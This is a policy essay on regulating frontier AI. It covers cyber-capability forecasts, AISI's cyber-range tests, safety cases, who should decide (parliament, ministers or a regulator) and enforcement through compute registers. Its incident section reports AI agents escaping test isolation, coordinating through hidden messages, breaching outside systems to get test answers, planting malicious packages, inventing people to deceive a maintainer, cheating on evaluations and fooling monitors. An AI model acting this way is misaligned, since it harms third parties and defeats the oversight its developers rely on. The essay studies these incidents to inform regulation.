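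Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump in a dangerous ability. Suppose a cyberattack has 32 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32). If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, that figure rises to about 72%. Someone who tracked only complete attacks would see a nearly harmless model become a dangerous one, even though its performance on single steps had improved only modestly.

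Another way to forecast is to extend past trends. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Over a year, the November estimate implies nearly threefold growth and the February one nearly sixfold. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

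AISI could not tell how much better the new models were, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and the models succeeded almost every time. They did so even though AISI limited how much text they could process per task. Without that limit, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a figure at all.

The trends still have some value, because an official could reasonably have concluded from them that models were improving fast and would continue to. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's February estimate, even though the two organisations used different tasks. But AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and does not show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold, which is the information a condition on building would depend on.

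### How quickly models beat AISI's hardest test

AISI also tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

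Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had beaten it in every run they completed.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
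|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. The designers did not plant a route through it. The models started without login details and had to recover an administrator's credential from the research section. AISI told them only the objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

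Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

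The configuration error may explain some of AISI's surprise, since its prediction was about a harder test than the one the models took. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could produce stronger results (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and that progress was still faster than it predicted. Few organisations have more experience of testing frontier models, so a ministry or a new regulator would be unlikely to forecast much better.

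### Tests during training

A developer can save a copy of a model partway through training, test it, and decide whether to continue. Such checks need to be frequent. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed a second range that no model had beaten before. A regulator who had examined only the earlier version would have underestimated the model.

In August 2026, while developing its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI concluded from tests that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company defines this level partly as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. AISI's results in December support OpenAI's assessment.

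A test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). AISI later found that the same model could compromise AISI's own hardened network every time. Irregular may have used harder targets. But a regulator who read only Irregular's assessment might have been too reassured, because a model can fail at an attack in one test and succeed in another that gives it more time, better tools or a slightly easier route.

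Test scores are harder to interpret when models cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that METR could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in ordinary use, which makes the results weaker evidence.

### The incidents of 2026

Warning signs appeared during training before the breach at Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to leave messages in a shared software store and reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the people who handled a security incident involving the store did not understand its significance. They rebuilt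 the store, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

Within days, the agents had set up a new message board. They were stuck on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents searched for answers at Hugging Face and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Many already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the test would not accept it, so they continued the break-in without improving their scores. Some agents refused to take part.

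OpenAI also paused an unreleased model that summer after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in the public store that supplies most software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

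Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly wrote that it was. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation for the attacks. Anthropic then restarted the model from several points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

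Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved by permitted means. It has since added one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the new exercise tests for a failure that Anthropic already knows about. A regulator also cannot assume that newer models behave better. AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

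The government's own testers also lost control of an exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

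AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. It had judged the risk of this acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules.

In October, Anthropic reported other unintended actions during tests and internal use. They included a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide and incomplete visa applications on a US government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

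### Why a release rule would have come too late

The most damaging of these incidents happened during testing, so a condition on release would not have prevented them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the model that led the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype "never intended for public release", so such a condition would never have applied to it.

Requiring more tests could make the problem worse. To find out the most a model can do, testers usually turn off its safeguards and give it a difficult goal. Frequent tests during training would mean doing this more often, with models that nobody yet understands. A law that requires such tests should therefore set conditions for them, such as isolation from the internet, live monitoring, and a named person with authority to stop the test.

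Testers can isolate a model from the internet, as AISI did when it ran Zero Energy (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). But an isolated test may understate what the model can do, because a real attacker could use the internet. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

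### What a safety case can add

AISI defines a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe in a specific setting, such as a training run or a release. The developer starts with a broad claim, for example that a model will not help anyone carry out a major cyberattack, and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. The developer may argue that the model lacks the ability to help, or that safeguards will stop people from using that ability.

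It is easier to argue that a system is unable to cause serious harm than that safeguards will prevent it from doing so. AISI published a template for the inability argument in 2024 that covers cyberattacks, but the argument no longer works for the latest models. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, so it now has to argue from safeguards.

It is difficult to prove that safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reports that in tests where requests try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refuses 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^8 = 51%). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring of suspicious accounts. But a reviewer would need to know how well all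 these defences work together against someone who keeps trying.

The reviewer would also need to test the final version. AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release.

A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have contained these claims:

- **The agents cannot reach the internet.** OpenAI had tested the isolation, so the evidence would have looked good, but the unknown flaw made the claim false.
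- **The agents cannot communicate with one another.** One of OpenAI's teams had seen evidence against this in late May.
- **Staff will notice an escape and stop it.** OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests.

A careful reviewer could have rejected this case by asking for evidence of monitoring, even without discovering the flaw. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses with the public version of ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. A safety case written for the released product would therefore have described a much safer system than the one OpenAI was testing, which is why AISI's definition ties the argument to a particular context.

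Safety cases are better for finding missing safeguards than for proving that existing ones are enough. When Anthropic ran its monitors on transcripts of its incidents, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. If safeguards can fail in ways their designers did not foresee, even an honest and thorough safety case may be wrong, which supports Westover's doubts about using safety cases to approve dangerous models.

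### Wait, or take small steps

People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Some think developers should not build a more dangerous system until someone can measure its danger in advance. They argue that tests come too late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it, and a superintelligent one might do irreversible harm during the test.

The problem with waiting is that researchers have learned much of what they know about these failures by studying the models that caused them. Nobody had designed a test for Mythos 5's biased reasoning before Mythos 5 existed. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause, and they still have plenty to learn from them. But at some point they would have to test whether their methods work on a more capable system, and a law that banned building one would prevent that.

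Others would let developers proceed in small steps, with a check at each. OpenAI is taking a version of this approach with its largest planned training run of the kind that rewards models for completing tasks. It is delaying the run while it trains and tests at a smaller scale, checks its safeguards and gathers more evidence about model behaviour. OpenAI says it also now has an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. Under a law, someone other than the developer would decide whether a model had passed, and a waiting period such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days could give them time to do so.

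Small steps are safe only if danger grows gradually enough for the checks to catch it and the checks themselves do no serious harm. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor always did, so a step as large as one product generation is evidently too big. But a pass-or-fail result can hide gradual progress, and partial scores from versions between the two models might have shown the ability developing.

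Regulators could collect evidence on this question by asking developers, before each step, for a sealed forecast of the new model's abilities and of how often it would break rules in tests. If the results fell within the predicted ranges over many steps, including for abilities that had not appeared before, the case for small steps would be much stronger. Repeated surprises as large as AISI's would favour waiting.

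It also matters whether serious failures give warning. OpenAI's failure gave warning at least six weeks before the breach, and better monitoring and communication might have prevented the breach. Anthropic's January incident supports the other side, because the company took about seven months to find it. Regulators could measure how common such delays are by secretly planting examples of misbehaviour in developers' test records and timing how long developers take to find them. If developers regularly missed the examples, or found them only after the next model was in training, a check at each step would offer little protection.

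## Whether parliament, ministers or a regulator should decide

A law that restricts the risk from AI has to specify who decides how much risk is acceptable. Parliament has the best claim to speak for everyone who bears the risk, but ministers can act faster and a specialist regulator knows more. Some constitutions also limit how much of this decision a legislature may hand over.

### Whether a legislature can have a duty to act

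In the 1970s a West German farmer challenged the permit for a nuclear reactor being built near his land at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes. The government had issued the permit under a 1959 atomic energy law. The court hearing his case doubted that legislators had foreseen such a reactor, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the law was still valid.

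The Constitutional Court upheld the law in August 1978. It held that the legislature, rather than a ministry alone, must make the basic decision for or against nuclear power, because the technology affects so many people's rights and living conditions. But the legislature had already made that decision in 1959 and didn't have to vote again on every type of reactor. The court also rejected the idea that parliament must take every important decision simply because voters elect it.

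The court also held that if developments nobody could have foreseen undermine the basis for a law, the constitution may require the legislature to check whether the original decision is still right.

The judges accepted that some risk would remain. They reasoned that requiring a law to rule out all danger with certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and prevent the state from permitting almost any technology. Officials could license a reactor only if harm was "practically" excluded, judged by the standards of science and technology, and citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty. The court gave no number for this residual risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe would fail the test, but it is unclear whether a 1 in 200,000 chance would pass.

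The 1959 law required precautions to match "the state of science and technology", and the court approved of this vague phrase because it let the standard rise without a new vote. Under the court's reading, officials must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers can't yet provide it. A similar clause in an AI law would be much stricter than a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, because a developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that nobody knew how to build one.

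The Kalkar reactor never operated, despite the win in court. Builders finished it in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia would not grant the final permits, and the project's backers gave up in 1991.

The reasoning in Kalkar applies only partly to AI. The state was licensing reactors and the court asked who had to authorise the licences, but no German authority licenses the training of AI models. A citizen who wanted a court to order new legislation would have to rely on the state's general duty to protect life. German courts usually find a breach of that duty only when the state has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate.

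### A European duty to legislate against a known danger

The European Court of Human Rights went further in April 2024, in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. They argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

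The judges objected to gaps in Swiss law. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or otherwise worked out how much greenhouse gas it could still emit, and it had missed its own target for 2020. The court said a state must set a timetable and limits, keep them up to date using the best available evidence, and act in good time. It gave governments little freedom over whether to have adequate targets, but a lot over how to meet them.

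If the court treated AI as it treated climate change, a government would have to define an unacceptable level of risk but could choose between a ban, licences and other rules. That would address the first of the ten gaps the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British safeguards. But the climate judgment relied on decades of scientific reports and on targets that governments had already agreed. There is no comparable agreement about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

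An older case, Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), may be a closer match. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. The same court held that the right to life requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Someone would still have to persuade the judges that training a frontier model counts as a dangerous activity. The cyberattacks during tests in 2026 would make that easier, although nobody died in them.

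Even a successful claimant might not get a new law, because the European court can't write or repeal national statutes. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough and need not act further on the judgment.

### Britain binds its ministers instead

British courts can't order Parliament to pass a law, so nobody can sue in them to get an AI safety law. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to violate human rights, but it expressly excludes Parliament, and also excludes a minister's failure to propose legislation. A court can declare an existing statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force. If Parliament does pass an AI safety law, it can't stop a later Parliament from repealing it.

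Parliament can, however, put ministers under a duty. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the responsible minister must ensure that Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. Ministers set an emissions limit for each five-year period, and both Houses must approve it. An independent committee advises on the limits and reports to Parliament every year, and the government must respond to its reports.

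Courts have enforced parts of this duty. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister who approved it had not been told how much each policy would contribute. The court rejected a replacement plan in 2024. In both cases it required ministers to have a proper basis for their climate policies but left the choice of policies to them.

An AI law could make a minister responsible for keeping the risk from frontier AI below a stated limit, with AISI or a new committee reporting to Parliament on progress. This duty would be harder to enforce than a carbon emissions target, because officials can't measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way they can measure emissions. A court could still check whether the minister had obtained estimates of the risk, considered them and published a plan.

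The Climate Change Act also shows that Parliament can make a large decision with little scrutiny. The act originally set a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050. In June 2019 the government raised the target to 100% through delegated legislation, which the Commons debated for about 90 minutes and passed without a formal vote. Parliament can also repeal the act, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so.

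### Finland's vote on each reactor

Finland has let its parliament decide on individual nuclear projects. Under the *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), a company that wants to build a nuclear power station must first get a "decision-in-principle". The Act's purpose, as translated by Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, is to keep nuclear energy "in line with the overall good of society", and a new plant must meet the same test.

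1. The company applies to the government. The nuclear safety authority makes a preliminary assessment, and the municipality where the plant would stand must agree to it.
2. The government decides whether the plant is in line with the overall good of society. If not, the project ends there.
3. If the government approves, its decision goes to parliament, which can uphold it or reverse it but not amend it.
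4. The company then applies to the government for a construction licence and later an operating licence. Parliament doesn't vote again.

The political decision comes before the detailed engineering, so a company learns whether a plant has political approval before spending billions on it. Parliament therefore decides without knowing exactly what the company will build. In 2002 the company was still considering six designs from several countries, with outputs from 1,000 to 1,600 megawatts.

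Finland's parliament could overturn the government's support for a new nuclear reactor, and it did so in 1993. In February of that year the government supported a fifth reactor by 11 votes to six, according to *Finnish Government reiterates its support for fifth nuclear plant* (1993). Parliament rejected it later that year by 107 votes to 90, after a campaign to pressure its members (WISE's *finnish government approves fifth reactor parliament votes still unclear* (2002)).

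The power company TVO applied again in November 2000. A local resident's objection delayed the case until a court rejected the objection in December 2001. On 17 January 2002 ministers voted ten to six in favour (Modern Power Systems, 2002). They argued that Finland was not building enough power stations, needed to replace coal to meet its climate commitments, and could expect steadier prices from nuclear power. Committees then examined the plan, and parliament approved it on 24 May by 107 votes to 92 (Aarsaether, *Finland approves first nuclear reactor since Chernobyl*, 2002). The environment minister, Satu Hassi, resigned over the decision (Down To Earth, *Row n-gulfs Finland*, 2002).

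The ministers' votes were nearly the same in both cases, but parliament made opposite decisions. If eight members had changed sides in 2002, parliament would have refused again. Ministers who knew this had a strong reason to prepare a case that could persuade people outside the government.

Parliament took about 18 weeks to vote on the new reactor, Olkiluoto 3, which did not begin regular production until 2023, so most of the delay had other causes. Approval also didn't guarantee that a plant would be built. In 2010 parliament approved two more reactors (Finland Abroad's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*), but the companies later abandoned both.

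### Why Finland is giving the vote up

On 17 June 2026 the Finnish parliament, the Eduskunta, voted 126 to 61 to replace the 1987 law, according to Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The government will still decide whether a plant serves the overall good of society, but under section 301 it will only have to send parliament a report on its decision (Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026)). Members can debate the report but can't reverse the decision. The economy ministry will decide alone on projects with a total heat output of up to 50 megawatts.

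Finland's government wanted to attract investment and make nuclear projects faster and more predictable, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. The government considered a parliamentary vote unnecessary and a poor fit with the new licensing system. The law allows for small reactors of standard design that companies could build in many places, and a parliamentary vote on each would be slow and repetitive.

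The parliament's Constitutional Law Committee recalled that the old vote had departed from the constitution in force in 1987, so legislators had to pass the law by the special procedure for constitutional exceptions (Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 26/2026 vp* (2026)). It found that leaving the decision to the government fits the present constitution. This is consistent with Kalkar, where the German court required the legislature to decide whether the country should use nuclear power, but not whether a company should build a particular plant.

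Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance opposed the change. She argued that parliament "represents the whole of society", so nobody should bypass it when judging society's overall good. She also thought the law served developers' financial interests more than the public's (Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 67/2026 rd* (2026)). Juha Hänninen of the governing National Coalition Party replied that people have to trust professionals in such matters.

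The size of the majority doesn't show how many members agreed with him about parliament's role. The Left Alliance and the Social Democrats also objected that the new law dropped a ban on nuclear weapons, and Lauri Lyly, a Social Democrat, called the rest of the law quite appropriate.

In June 2026, by contrast, Estonia's parliament passed the country's first law on nuclear power stations by 63 votes to 10, after adding a requirement that parliament approve any decision to build one (World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*). Estonia has no nuclear power stations, so the first approval would also commit the country to a new technology. Finland, which has five reactors, made that commitment long ago. A parliament therefore has a stronger reason to vote on the first AI system of a new and dangerous kind than on later ones.

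### What the AI proposals leave to legislators

None of the main AI bills would have legislators vote on individual models. They differ over which of the general rules need a vote.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, to replace the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The resolution would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. It would usually also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, because the bill provides no faster procedure.

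Suppose better algorithms let a company train a dangerous model with half the threshold amount of computing power. The secretary could propose a lower threshold the next day, but the law wouldn't cover the company until Congress acted, and Congress might never act. The need for congressional approval would also stop a secretary from raising the threshold to exempt a favoured company. Congress would at least hear about the problem, because the secretary would have to send it an updated plan for federal oversight every year.

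The British bill drafted by ControlAI gives most decisions to the home secretary, with varying degrees of parliamentary control:

| Home secretary's decision | Parliament's role under the draft |
|---|---|
| Adding a dangerous skill to the list | Must vote to approve |
| Removing a computing supplier from the register of regulated suppliers | Must vote to approve |
| Adding a resource to monitor, alongside computing power | Can object |
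| Setting the precautions that developers must take | Receives an assessment first, then can object |
| Ordering an emergency halt | None at first, but receives reasons if the home secretary renews the order |

The requirements for a parliamentary vote are uneven. Ministers could impose precautions on every AI developer in the country without a vote, but MPs would have to vote before a single supplier could leave a register. Adding to the list of forbidden research aims also seems meant to need a vote, but the clause that requires it refers to the wrong subsection.

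The power to object is weak in practice. Members normally have 40 days to reject rules made under the negative procedure, and the government largely controls whether the Commons debates them. The Commons last rejected such a rule in 1979.

The draft partly compensates by making the home secretary explain the precautions before setting them, in a "precautionary assessment" laid before Parliament. The assessment would set out how AI development could improve each dangerous skill, how each precaution would reduce that risk, why the precautions are adequate together, and why they restrict no more than necessary. A committee could ask outside experts to find the weakest step. Critics could also challenge specific claims, which they can rarely do when ministers simply announce that a rule is proportionate.

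The minister would have to review the assessment at least every six months, which is frequent for a statute but slow compared with AI progress. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The draft also doesn't expressly require the minister to publish the result of a review that leads to no change, so Parliament might not learn whether the review was thorough.

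The Commons committee would instead have ministers set the limits on risk and a new regulator enforce them. According to SCL, the committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. The committee relies on ministers' accountability to Parliament, which often means MPs question a minister after the minister has made a decision. That is weak protection if the decision can't be undone, so a limit on catastrophic risk should need a vote in Parliament first.

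The choice of minister also matters. ControlAI chose the home secretary, who is responsible for security. This reduces the kind of conflict of interest the energy department had over the reactors in 2010, but may create a bias against approval.

### American limits on sharing the decision

Congress can't simply copy the Finnish vote or the British negative procedure, because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, stay in the United States. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House of Representatives did so in 1975. The Court struck down this power by seven votes to two.

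An AI law can't let the Senate alone cancel an agency's approval of a model. Both chambers together could do so only with the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto. Since agencies usually carry out the president's policies, a president would rarely sign a resolution against one of their decisions. Congress already has a fast procedure for rejecting new regulations, but it has succeeded almost only when a new president had recently taken office and agreed to discard a predecessor's rules.

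S. 2938 avoids the problem by requiring a joint resolution before a new definition takes effect. Congress could similarly prohibit a whole class of systems, such as superintelligence, until it enacts a joint resolution permitting them. Either chamber could then block permission by doing nothing. The default matters much more in the United States than in Britain, because many more people in the United States can prevent a change.

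A second case, Loper Bright v. Raimondo, affects how much Congress can leave to an agency. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

The dispute arose because the law let the agency put government observers on herring boats but did not specify whether it could make the boats' owners pay for them. Amodei's proposal to embed outside experts in AI companies raises the same question, and a careful drafter would answer it in the statute.

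Under the ruling, if Congress prohibited models with an "unreasonable risk" and said nothing more, judges would have the final say on what that meant. But the court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, within limits that judges enforce. Congress could therefore set the goal, list the harms that count, and authorise an agency to set and update the thresholds. Courts still defer to agencies on many questions of fact, such as what a test result shows about a model.

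A US regulator needs especially clear authority from Congress to make a large decision. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the EPA use an old, general power to shift electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised such a major step. An agency that tried to stop the training of frontier AI models under a vague power to promote safety would probably lose for the same reason.

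### Legitimacy against speed and expertise

Koskela's argument is strongest for decisions about values. Whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for faster medical progress isn't a technical question, so an engineer's answer deserves no more weight than a nurse's. Members of a legislature also have to defend their votes in public, and because the legislature includes the opposition, its decision is more likely to survive a change of government than one made by ministers alone.

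The argument is much weaker when the decision concerns one model. Few legislators could judge whether a safety case had a hidden flaw, and the rest would probably follow their party or an expert they already trusted. Much of the evidence would also be secret, because publishing how a model helps make a virus would be dangerous. ControlAI's draft deals with a similar problem by giving the government's full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read classified material. The committee could check that ministers had described secret test results fairly, but other legislators would have to trust its judgement.

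Hänninen is right that professionals should judge safety. But if a statute doesn't set an acceptable level of danger, the regulator will have to choose one while deciding a case, probably without admitting it. Companies would then press the regulator for a lenient interpretation, and the public would hardly notice.

Ministers are a compromise between parliament and a regulator. They can act in a day, and voters can remove their government. But a few powerful people can easily reach them. In May 2026, for example, the White House dropped the signing of its draft AI order after a night of lobbying. Letting ministers set the general limit but not decide individual cases would reduce this danger, because a lobbyist for one company would have to get a published rule changed for every company.

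British monetary policy already divides decisions between ministers and a specialist body. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Ministers can override the committee only in extreme economic circumstances, and their order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The arrangement depends on a target that everyone can measure. An AI regulator that was too lenient might look successful until a disaster, so Parliament would need other evidence of its performance, such as near misses and independent checks of its past decisions.

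### A model that is ready in six weeks

Suppose a company tells the British government that it will be ready to release a new model in six weeks. If Parliament had to approve each model and took about 18 weeks, as Finland's did in 2002, the vote would come about 12 weeks after the model was ready. With five companies each releasing four models a year, about seven models would be awaiting a vote at any time. A summer recess can take up all six weeks before members begin their review. By the time they voted, the company would probably have a newer version that the evidence didn't cover.

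Leaving everything to a minister would meet the deadline, but the minister would have to decide how much risk is acceptable while applying that limit to a particular company, under pressure from that company.

The work fits into six weeks if Parliament has done its part beforehand. It would have passed a statute listing the harms that count, putting the burden of proof on the developer, and making refusal the default when evidence is missing. Ministers would have proposed the risk limit and the capability thresholds, and both Houses would have approved them. The regulator would then only have to apply them:

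- **Week 1:** The company submits its safety case and gives AISI access to the model.
- **Weeks 2 to 4:** AISI tests the model and its safeguards, while the regulator's staff look for gaps in the argument.
- **Week 5:** The company answers their objections. If it changes the model or its safeguards in an important way, the clock stops until AISI has tested the new version.
- **Week 6:** The regulator approves the release, approves it with conditions, or refuses, and publishes as much of its reasoning as it safely can.

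Three weeks is enough time for many tests if each takes a day or two, but reaching a judgement is harder. If Westover's doubts about safety cases are justified, the regulator may have to refuse every very dangerous model. Parliament should decide beforehand whether it wants that result.

Finland's new nuclear law similarly divides the decisions that follow the political one. The government grants the main licences, but the nuclear safety authority must separately approve the first loading of fuel, the first start of the reactor and later stages of bringing it into service. An AI regulator could likewise approve internal use first, then release to a few partners, then general release.

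Some cases won't fit the rules. If AISI discovers in week 4, for example, that the model has a dangerous ability that no threshold covers, the regulator should be able to hold the release briefly while ministers propose a new threshold and Parliament votes on it. If the danger is immediate, for example because the model is attacking outside systems, a minister or the regulator needs to be able to stop it within hours and seek Parliament's approval afterwards.

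Parliament's approval can become a formality if it votes after a measure has taken effect. England's first Covid lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, more than five weeks later. But a late vote is less harmful for a pause in AI than for a lockdown, because a pause affects far fewer people and the company can release the model if Parliament disagrees. The same procedure should not be used to permit an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

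The statute must also set out what happens if Parliament doesn't vote in time. For a model that stays on the company's machines, the hold could reasonably lapse after 28 days, so that ministers can't stop a company indefinitely by avoiding a debate. For a model whose weights the company wants to publish, the hold should remain in place until Parliament decides.

A company that has already paid for training will object that the state changed the rules too late. Finland's new law partly addresses this complaint. If the government refuses an operating licence solely because the finished plant is no longer in line with the overall good of society, the company can claim reasonable compensation for the direct costs of building it. The rule does not apply if the plant is unsafe. An AI law could similarly compensate developers when Parliament has simply become more cautious, but not when a new danger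 is discovered, which developers should bear as a business risk. But compensation for a frontier model could run to billions, which would give ministers a reason to keep a bad limit. They could avoid most of that cost by asking Parliament to set the limit before companies start training.

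## How the rules could be enforced on companies

Refusing a company permission to train a frontier AI system has little effect if the company can train it unnoticed. Such training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips running for months, and those chips come from very few places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that only one to three companies in the world carry out many of the steps in the AI supply chain. By comparison, each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

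ControlAI's draft bill sets out detailed enforcement powers. The group wrote them to prevent superintelligence, but a government could use most of them to enforce a milder precondition. Suppose a British developer wants to train a model on 10,000 chips for four months, using about 10^26 operations.

### Getting the chips

Under clause 12, suppliers designated by the home secretary, such as chip sellers and cloud companies, would keep registers of who uses how much computing capacity and for what purpose. They would also send the home secretary regular reports on their total capacity and each large customer's share, and hand over the full register on request.

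Officials would therefore learn that the developer had rented 10,000 chips, but perhaps not that it was training a model, because it could tell the supplier it was running a chatbot. Even suppliers that the home secretary had not designated would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using their chips to commit an offence. A developer with its own data centre would be harder to monitor. The home secretary could designate it as a supplier, but the register covers capacity made available to others, and the draft does not clearly require a company to record its own use.

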